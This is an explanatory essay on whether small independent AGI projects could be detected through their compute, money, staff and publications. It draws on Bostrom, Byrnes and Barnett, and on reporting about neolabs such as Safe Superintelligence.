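# Small independent AGI projects: whether they can be detected, and what happens if a government takes one over

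## What a small AGI project is and what traces it leaves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at all intellectual tasks. Most work on building either one happens inside a few large companies that governments know about, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A small independent project is an attempt to build AGI by one person or a private team of up to a few dozen, outside those companies and government. For a state, such a project raises the questions of whether anyone could find it and whether a government that found it could buy it, give it binding orders or confiscate it.

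The answers depend heavily on what a project physically consists of, and so on how people make AI models.

### Training, weights and compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with people supplying the expertise to combine them. Compute means computing work, or the hardware that does it. The work is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training job is measured in total FLOP.

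Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training takes more compute than any other part of development. Afterwards the weights can stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of the file containing them can run the model, or many copies of it at once if the hardware allows. The chips used for training are then no longer essential, so a government that seizes them after training may not stop others from running the model.

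Developers also find better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for some ability halves every year. After seven years it would have fallen by a factor of 128, and a job that once required a hundred graphics cards would fit on one. Real progress may be less smooth. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a better idea but used about as much data and compute as others already had.

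### Three sizes of project

Three imaginary projects will serve as examples. The smallest is one person with a gaming graphics card of the kind millions of people own. The middle one is a team of five with eight Nvidia H100s, which are data-center AI chips. The H100 is also a common unit of computing capacity, and an "H100-equivalent" is capacity equal to one of them. The largest project is a funded laboratory with a few dozen staff and thousands of H100s.

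An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable allowance. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. For the team of five this gives

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ FLOP in a year.

The eight chips, the rest of the server and its cooling together draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly what eight American homes use on average. One gaming card performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so it would take a century to match one year of the team's computing. A laboratory with 4,000 H100s has 500 times the team's hardware, performs about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year and draws about 5 megawatts.

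| Project | Training compute in a year | Power draw | Time to repeat GPT-3's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, one gaming card | 10²¹ FLOP | under 1 kilowatt | about 300 years |
| Five people, eight H100s | 10²³ FLOP | about 10 kilowatts | about 3 years |
| Laboratory, 4,000 H100s | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 5 megawatts | 2 to 3 days |

GPT-3 is the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, with a reported training compute of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It was nowhere near AGI. So the two smaller projects cannot get there by training a model from scratch in the way the large companies do. They would need a far more efficient method. (The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that with the right one a single graphics card could be enough.)

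These totals can mislead, though, because they count only the compute that a project uses itself. A team can start from weights that another company trained and published, in which case most of the compute was used earlier, in that company's data center. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token the model reads or writes. The team of five could therefore train a model of 10 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens in a year. At the same 40% use, the same eight chips could then process roughly 160,000 tokens per second with that model, so hardware that is barely adequate for training a model can run many copies of it. Some laws nevertheless impose duties only when training compute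 exceeds a set amount.

### Neolabs and Safe Superintelligence

The largest of the three examples has real counterparts, which investors and journalists call neolabs. These are startups, often led by researchers who have left a big AI company or a university, that put long-term research ahead of sales. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reported in October 2026 that *The Economist* had counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion among them. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released anything commercial. Slightly more than half had published code, and about a dozen had not.

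The number of neolabs depends on the definition. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab*, an investor's account, reports that more than 40 neolabs together raised $40 billion in three years. Not every neolab is a small AGI project. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* includes Humans&, which raised $480 million for AI that helps people work together, and Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific research. Reflection AI has about 230 employees, too many for a project of a few dozen people.

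Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is closer to a small AGI project. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI gives its purpose as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and lists offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by the company FutureSearch, puts SSI's staff at around 50 and the money it has raised at about $8 billion. Its staff is at the upper end of "a few dozen" people, but it has as much money as a large corporation.

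SSI's existence is public, but outsiders know little about what it has built. When Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the laboratory had yet to release any notable model or research paper. Little is known about the direction of its work beyond Sutskever's remark, quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions." In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported rumours that a first model was days away, but no release followed.

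According to NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker invested in SSI after "rare access" to its "closely guarded research". This is weak evidence that the research is good, because Nvidia was gaining a customer that had until then relied mainly on Google's chips and so had every reason to sound impressed. It is better evidence about secrecy. To get ten times its compute, SSI had to show its work to a supplier and then announce the deal jointly with it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's public explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Outsiders could learn from this that SSI believed its research was promising, but not what the research was.

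People disagree about whether laboratories of this size matter for AGI. FutureSearch thinks their chances are low, and expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious. Its median forecast for SSI's first frontier model, meaning roughly one among the world's top five, is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. The case for the neolabs rests on the belief that the current kind of language model will never reach human-level intelligence. Mint attributes this belief to many leading researchers, but the big companies reject it, and so far each new generation of models has been evidence against it. Even if most neolabs fail, though, a state that worries about small projects needs to worry about one finding a method that needs much less compute, and that lab's abilities would also be the hardest to infer from its compute.

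### What each project leaves behind

There are seven kinds of trace to look for: chips, electricity, money, staff, communications, publications and released products.

| Trace | One person, one gaming card | Five people, eight H100s | Laboratory, thousands of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | A shop sale, one among millions | A server order or cloud rental, like those of many universities and startups | Large contracts with a chip maker or cloud company |
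| Electricity | Less than a space heater | Comparable to a small business | Megawatts, in a data center |
| Money | A few thousand dollars at most | Some hundreds of thousands of dollars, from savings or a few backers | Hundreds of millions or billions, from professional investors |
| Staff | Nobody besides the founder | Five people, with former colleagues who may wonder where they went | Dozens of specialists whom rivals know by name |
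| Communications | Perhaps none about the work | Messages and shared code among five people | Constant traffic among staff, suppliers and investors |
| Publications | Only if the person chooses | Only if the team chooses | Only if the laboratory chooses |
| Released products | Only if the person chooses | Only if the team chooses | Only if the laboratory chooses |

Chips and electricity get most of the attention in policy work, with good reason. AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and weights are information that people can copy at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable" for this reason, but their argument is about large-scale AI, which often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that consumes a lot of power. Neither of the smaller projects fits that description. In the same paper, they recommend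 leaving small-scale compute out of governance altogether, partly to protect privacy, and concede that small-scale uses which pose major risks probably call for other approaches. A regulator who followed this advice would deliberately leave the graphics card unmonitored, and most likely the eight H100s too.

Even a perfect register of chips would show only how much computing capacity a project has, and an AGI project is defined by its aim. The gaming card might be running a game, and eight H100s might belong to a hospital research group or a company that edits photographs. Electricity use is an even weaker sign of purpose, since a bakery could also draw 10 kilowatts. SSI's purpose is known because the company put it on its website. A laboratory of the same size that described itself as a maker of business software would leave almost identical records with its suppliers and its bank.

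Money and people are more informative traces, at least for the largest of these projects. The press reports funding rounds within days, though not always exactly. In the summer of 2026, published funding totals for SSI ranged from "more than $7 billion" in SiliconANGLE to $8 billion in FutureSearch. Investors want some account of what they are paying for, and sometimes a government is one of them. Britain's Sovereign AI fund holds a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, a neolab founded by the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver, so the British government already has a shareholder's view of a research laboratory without a product. When a project rents hardware, the supplier can also know about the project. Reflection AI, for example, rents its computing capacity on a SpaceX campus for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

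Small projects also lose staff. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* describes how Meta tried to buy SSI, failed, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025. It also describes a string of senior departures from Thinking Machines Lab, the neolab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Each of these people took knowledge of the work to a competitor. SSI's small size protects it somewhat. FutureSearch found only two people there whom it could publicly verify as former senior staff of the three leading companies, and expected just three a year later. In Dina's report, Levy summarised the approach as "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". A small team limits the number of people who could reveal the work, but its computer becomes steadily easier to detect.

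Unlike the other traces, publications and products exist only if the project chooses to release them. They also reveal the most about what a project can do. An open laboratory can disclose a lot. When Thinking Machines Lab launched a model in November 2026, it published the number of weights (594 billion, of which 17 billion are active at a time), a score on an independent index, an outline of the training and a list of known faults. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* adds that the company planned to release the weights themselves once outside safety testing was done. A government analyst could quickly learn more about that company's abilities than two years of reporting have revealed about SSI's.

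FutureSearch expects outsiders to find out about SSI's progress through leaks and the judgment of independent experts, rather than from a conclusive launch, much as they found out about Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. This depends on employees, investors or suppliers who know something and talk. The team of five has a few such people around it, while the person with the graphics card may have none.

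## Steven Byrnes's argument that one graphics card could be enough

The idea that AGI could come from one person or a tiny team is much older than ChatGPT. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued about it for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve its own design and soon become far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson thought that intelligence depends on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which no team could assemble alone. He expected firms to trade and copy each other's improvements, so that their abilities would rise more or less together, as in the industrial revolution. When they debated again in person in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his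 view.

So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about project size. The strongest models come from companies that spend billions on data centers, and their rivals are usually only months behind.

### Bostrom on finding and seizing a project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that the size of the project that first built superintelligence would depend on the technical route. Copying a human brain in software would take expensive equipment and many specialists, so only a large project could do it. He was less sure about AI. He expected it to build on decades of work by scientists around the world, but thought one person or a small group might still supply the last critical idea and put everything together.

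Bostrom pointed out that a government can fairly easily find a project that uses a lot of physical equipment, but AI research might need only a personal computer. He therefore suggested watching researchers. Most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in AGI have degrees, papers, conference talks and colleagues, so an intelligence agency could identify them. A project that was secret from the start would be harder to find, because from outside it can look like ordinary software work. Only skilled analysts reading the code could tell the difference, and an agency would have enough of them to investigate only a few suspects. Bostrom also thought agencies might not understand the importance of what they saw.

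Bostrom expected a government that did understand to act. It could nationalize a project on its own territory. A powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project through theft, bribery, threats or military force, or destroy one it could not acquire. He was reasoning from incentives, since he had no example of a state taking over an AGI project. Each option also requires the state to know where the project is and to believe that it is close to success, and Bostrom thought both would be hardest with small AI projects.

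### The cortex as proof that a simple method exists

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) revived the idea that a small group could build AGI in a basement, updating it for the age of language models. Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AI safe, and he very much hopes that nobody builds it soon. He admits that most researchers in his field consider the basement scenario extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted.

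Byrnes begins with the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards all of it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with the same brain design as their ancestors on the African savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets. So a general learning method exists, and its description must be short. He calls this method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

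He also believes that language models don't have it. They get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, he thinks, limits them to what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but he doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same. His test for AGI is whether it could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

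In the last step of his argument, Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes compares his method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself go and chess, because getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human is hard, but going far beyond that level then takes little extra work.

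Bostrom's book contains a rough formula that makes the difference clear:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect language models to become superintelligent quickly usually assume enormous optimization power, much of it from AIs doing research. Byrnes assumes very low recalcitrance, so a small team is enough.

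The 30 person-years exclude all the work that comes before the first impressive result, and Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in that earlier work. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars on it, so his basement team would be finishing a job that a whole field had started, much as in Bostrom's version. Thirty person-years is six years of work for a team of five, or two years for a team of fifteen. Byrnes's own estimate ranges from about zero to two calendar years. He tends to say the method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that nobody knows.

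### From the brain's speed to the card's

The hardware estimate comes from an earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He started from a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation, on how much computing the human brain does. Brain cells send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by the average rate of spikes and by the FLOP needed to imitate the effect of one spike:

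10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Byrnes thought the high ends of Carlsmith's ranges were too cautious. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses and 1 FLOP per spike, which leaves a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. With Carlsmith's highest figure, the same AGI would need about 1,200 cards.

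Byrnes also thinks the true computing requirement could be about 100 times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly instead of imitating cells. He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. A perfectly faithful imitation of it needs a 3-gigahertz PC, but good-enough versions ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, about a 100-fold saving. However, people fully understood how the console worked, and Byrnes admits that he states the factor for the brain without justification.

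These figures are for running an AGI. Training one takes more compute, and a single card looks doubtful for that even on Byrnes's own numbers. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that training from scratch would take 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022 did. His comparison was GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP a year, one gaming card would take 20 years. A card can run several times faster with less precise numbers, but training would still take years. Byrnes says "many months" for a researcher who has only one card, so he must be counting on much of the extra factor of 100. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about two months. His argument therefore fits the team of five better than the person with a gaming card.

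### Memory and evolution

A brain has 100 trillion synapses, far more than the number of bytes in a gaming card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes argues that each synapse holds very little information. He guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, contains about 100 times as much of its kind of knowledge as a person has. A person's share would then be about 1 gigabyte, stored in roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised this to at most 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate, saying that he had left plenty of room for error. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's memory, and a card works much more slowly when it has to fetch data from elsewhere in the computer.

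Several readers of the hardware post thought the problem was worse than that. One pointed out that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only in calculations that reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. The brain's connections are sparse, and a program that imitated them would need new data for almost every operation. It would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and one card can fetch only 10¹², so it would need 100 cards. A computer engineer allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and estimated that the job would take 960 data-center chips and cost perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replied that nobody has to copy the brain connection by connection. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one piece of information in a thousand calculations.

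Nobody can determine how much hardware AGI would need without knowing the algorithm, but the amount matters a lot to a government trying to detect small projects. A small company could buy 100 gaming cards without attracting attention, whereas buying $50 million of data-center chips would involve investors, a supplier and a contract.

Another objection is that evolution tuned the brain over millions of generations, a huge amount of training that a 20-year childhood leaves out. Byrnes accepts that there was some hidden tuning but thinks there isn't much of it, because it had to fit in the genome. He also thinks a small team of programmers could find the important settings by trial and error. The genome does limit how much information evolution could add, but even a small amount of information can be very hard to find. For example, guessing a ten-digit combination can take up to ten billion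 attempts. So this evidence better supports the claim that the final system could be small than the claim that a small team could find it soon.

### Why hasn't anyone found it, and who would find it first?

If such a powerful method existed, one might expect somebody to have found it by now, given how much money is waiting for whoever does. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are rare. He offers a few: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that it can happen, but not that it is likely for a problem on which many thousands of people are working. (Peter Barnett has measured how much hardware past AI discoveries took, which is firmer evidence than suitcases.)

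Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more serious objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that someone will have a partial, inefficient version of the method before anyone has the complete one. A big company could make up for the inefficiency by using many more chips, or combine the partial method with language models. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Computers took many years to get from mediocre to superhuman play in chess and Go, and he estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to improve from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

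Byrnes thinks partial versions of the method will do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody will be impressed until it is nearly complete. Another commenter replied that evolution keeps only changes that help, so each part of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. A third pointed out that people who copy a finished design may assemble its parts in a different order. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece, for example, may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

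I think Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because language models are themselves an example. He estimates that their core idea can be explained in 30 pages, yet making it useful took years of work and rapidly growing compute. But he disagrees with Byrnes mainly about the order of events. If the method keeps getting more efficient, small projects will eventually be able to use it, and the large company's lead gives governments perhaps a year's warning.

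### Do large gains depend on scale?

The history of algorithmic progress also seems to favor large projects. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for a factor of less than 10. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added another factor of less than 10. That leaves a factor of more than 200 to explain.

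MIT FutureTech's own summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gap to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was the Transformer, which replaced an older network design. Its advantage is modest on a small computer but enormous on a huge one. If the next big idea works the same way, a person with one card would see only a small part of the benefit and might not realize the idea was important.

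Byrnes uses the same findings to support his own argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He takes this to mean that a field gets close to its limit soon after it finds the right idea, without thousands of person-years of small refinements. He also expects the new method to depend much less on data and compute than language models do. He calls the comparison fairly weak evidence, which seems right, since one can assume anything about a method that nobody has found yet.

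Byrnes's more useful example is the falling cost of training GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI trained it on 32 specialized chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat can now match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. Byrnes roughly breaks this 600-fold drop into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better training data. The team of five could therefore repeat GPT-2's training in a few hours, but the drop in cost took seven years, and most of it came from other people's hardware and data.

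The evidence on scale has policy implications that conflict with Byrnes's argument. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute, because more compute makes existing ideas more valuable even without new ones. If so, a government that controlled the large data centers would also slow algorithmic progress.

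### What Byrnes concludes about oversight

Byrnes expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train AGI from scratch. He thinks it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what runs in them, but only marginally. Ten H100s are, in his words, "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He had already argued in the hardware post that monitoring would not be enough even if training needed a giant data center, because the trained weights would eventually leak and many people could afford to adapt them.

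Several of the usual traces would also be missing. Byrnes expects the team to release no product before superintelligence, because its engineers would do better to spend their time improving the model than preparing a launch. The team would also have little reason to look for investors, because its computing bills would be so small.

A small project might well leave publications. Byrnes thinks the path to AGI runs through researchers who experiment with toy models (small demonstration programs) and post their papers and code online. Such researchers usually publish under their own names, which should help an agency that follows Bostrom's advice to watch people. The agency would find it hard to know which researchers matter, though. Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to look like a minor specialty until shortly before it works. He adds that people doing the most dangerous research tend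 to describe it in terms of safety, with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and that they mostly believe it themselves. He thinks a law against toy models and open publication is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, though others do propose such restrictions.

Byrnes can imagine a single group slowing things down, but only if it were far ahead of every other team, kept its algorithms secret, and spent its lead on careful testing. A government that took over the right project early enough might create those conditions, though Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

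### Language models in 2026

Byrnes doesn't argue for his belief that language models will never become AGI. He wrote in 2025 that we would find out "quite soon", and events since then count against him. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability. It attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

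In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, to answer the objection that someone would already have found his method. He wrote that nobody had proved the hypothesis either, and that billions of dollars might or might not have changed that. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its language model, Claude, had failed to prove it. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

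So money spent on AI did solve Byrnes's example, through language models. Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight. It is 17 million lines long and not yet elegant, but Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

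Byrnes had responded to earlier mathematical results that summer in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) and the discussion below it. He argued that models still get most of their ability from imitation and that training by trial and error changes them only slightly. He said mathematicians could understand the new results using ideas they already had, whereas a student needs years to learn number theory. He also said there was a kind of "figuring things out" that language models could not do, "not now and not ever".

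The Riemann proof is harder to fit into this account. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that an AI proof of a related result in October had used many familiar ideas, but that the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance. Byrnes could answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check and that Claude has still not founded a billion-dollar company. Understanding AI also considers it possible that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yet Byrnes admits that he finds it difficult to make concrete predictions based on the missing ability. Each result like the Riemann proof makes it less likely that language models have the permanent limit he describes.

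His hardware estimate could still be right, because it is based on the brain and doesn't require language models to fail. Better language models may even help researchers find the efficient method sooner. Byrnes expected them to be ordinary research tools, like a search engine, but that is hard to maintain about a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A small team can rent such a system too, but the large companies use their best models before anyone else does. Anthropic's August results, for example, came from an unreleased research version of Claude. If language models do find the efficient method, a company that governments already know about will probably have it first. Governments would then have to keep the method from spreading to tens of thousands of others.

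## Peter Barnett's study of the hardware behind AI discoveries

Byrnes used the brain to estimate the hardware needed for a method that nobody has found yet. Another way to judge how small a project could be is to look at what equipment people used to find existing methods. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, did this for two well-known language models in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He wanted to know whether a legal limit on hardware would also slow the discovery of better methods. If it didn't, people would sooner or later be able to build dangerous AI without exceeding the limit.

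### How Barnett counted

Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had published a lot of detail about the training. He read the reports on both models and their predecessors, and listed 36 methods that the developers used in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Then he read the original paper on each method and estimated the total FLOP of all its experiments, including models that the researchers trained only for comparison, and the combined speed of their chips. Where a paper left out the figures, he sometimes got them from the researchers.

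The Transformer is the most famous method on the list. The researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a data-center chip of the time, and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, is about as fast as eight P100s, so one person with that card could now do the same computing in about two weeks.

Other methods used far more compute. The last column of the table below shows how long the team of five would need to perform the same number of FLOP, with its chips running at the usual 40% of their top speed.

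| Method | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100-equivalents | Time on eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | Network design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data in and out of a chip's memory | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 2 days |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |
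| Chinchilla scaling laws | Divide compute between model size and training data | 10²³ | Unknown | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10²³ | Unknown | 4 years |

ZeRO is one of nine methods that needed almost no FLOP. It changes where the chips store their numbers but not the result of the calculation, so showing that it worked took only a few steps of training, but on a lot of chips at once.

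### Eight H100s would have been enough for about half

Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of these methods under either of two limits, one allowing nobody more than eight H100s and the other allowing nobody more total FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on chips do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

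A hardware limit looks even less effective when the full list of 36 methods is considered. Barnett could find what hardware was used to develop only 23 of them. Of those, 14 needed eight H100s or fewer, including one right at the limit. Seven of the other nine are ways to divide one training job among many chips. The limit would therefore have mostly blocked methods that are of no use to anyone complying with it.

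The 13 methods with unknown hardware probably needed more hardware. Ten of them took at least 10²² FLOP, which is more than a month of computation for eight H100s running nonstop. If all ten used larger clusters and the other three did not, 17 of the 36 methods would be within the limit, so "about half" is a fair summary. A team could also have run fewer chips for longer. 29 of the 36 methods took fewer total FLOP than the team of five could perform in a year.

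But newer methods have used more computing. Among methods that took more than negligible FLOP, the total per method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used by about 2.1. Chip performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must have been spending more. If the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. The team of five would need ten years to do that much computing, while the laboratory with 4,000 H100s would need a week. But the trends describe what researchers used when they had plenty of chips, and they might have managed with less.

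### Failed experiments and other missing costs

Barnett counted only published experiments, and most ideas fail before anyone writes a paper about them. At a large company, this unpublished work uses a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

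Failed experiments can use much less computing power on a small model. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, studied the contest's first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. They mostly used ideas from elsewhere, but the third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights. Chinese companies later used Muon in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

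In a follow-up, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most active contributors. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but each had paid only $3,000 to $4,000 for computing across all their records. They said that contestants commonly experiment on a single H100 and rent all eight only for the final tests. METR estimates that all the records took about 1,650 hours of work, roughly one person's working year, excluding the research behind the borrowed ideas. So a small team can afford to discover a useful method, even with the failures included.

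Barnett also left out later tests of a published method on large models, which can take much more compute than the discovery. He had no access to the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which run some of the largest experiments. Since he looked only at pretraining, his list excludes the techniques behind reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with much of the recent progress. The study is therefore good evidence that important discoveries have been possible on little hardware, but it isn't good evidence that the next important discovery will be possible on little hardware too.

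### Discovering a method and training a powerful model with it

Training GPT-4, which is a Transformer, took about 500,000 times as much compute as the experiments that introduced the Transformer. A government that failed to stop a discovery could therefore still stop people from using it to train a powerful model. This would give less protection if the new method also worked well at a small scale.

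The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that the switch to Transformers made training about 350 times more efficient. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, and the exact figure depends heavily on how they fit the trend for LSTMs. For very small training jobs, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved in the same time.

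Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this with a simple formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Suppose the team of five has T = 1, the laboratory has T = 500, and someone publishes a discovery that raises A from 1 to 100. The laboratory's ability rises from 500 to 50,000. The team's stays at 1, because it doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms.

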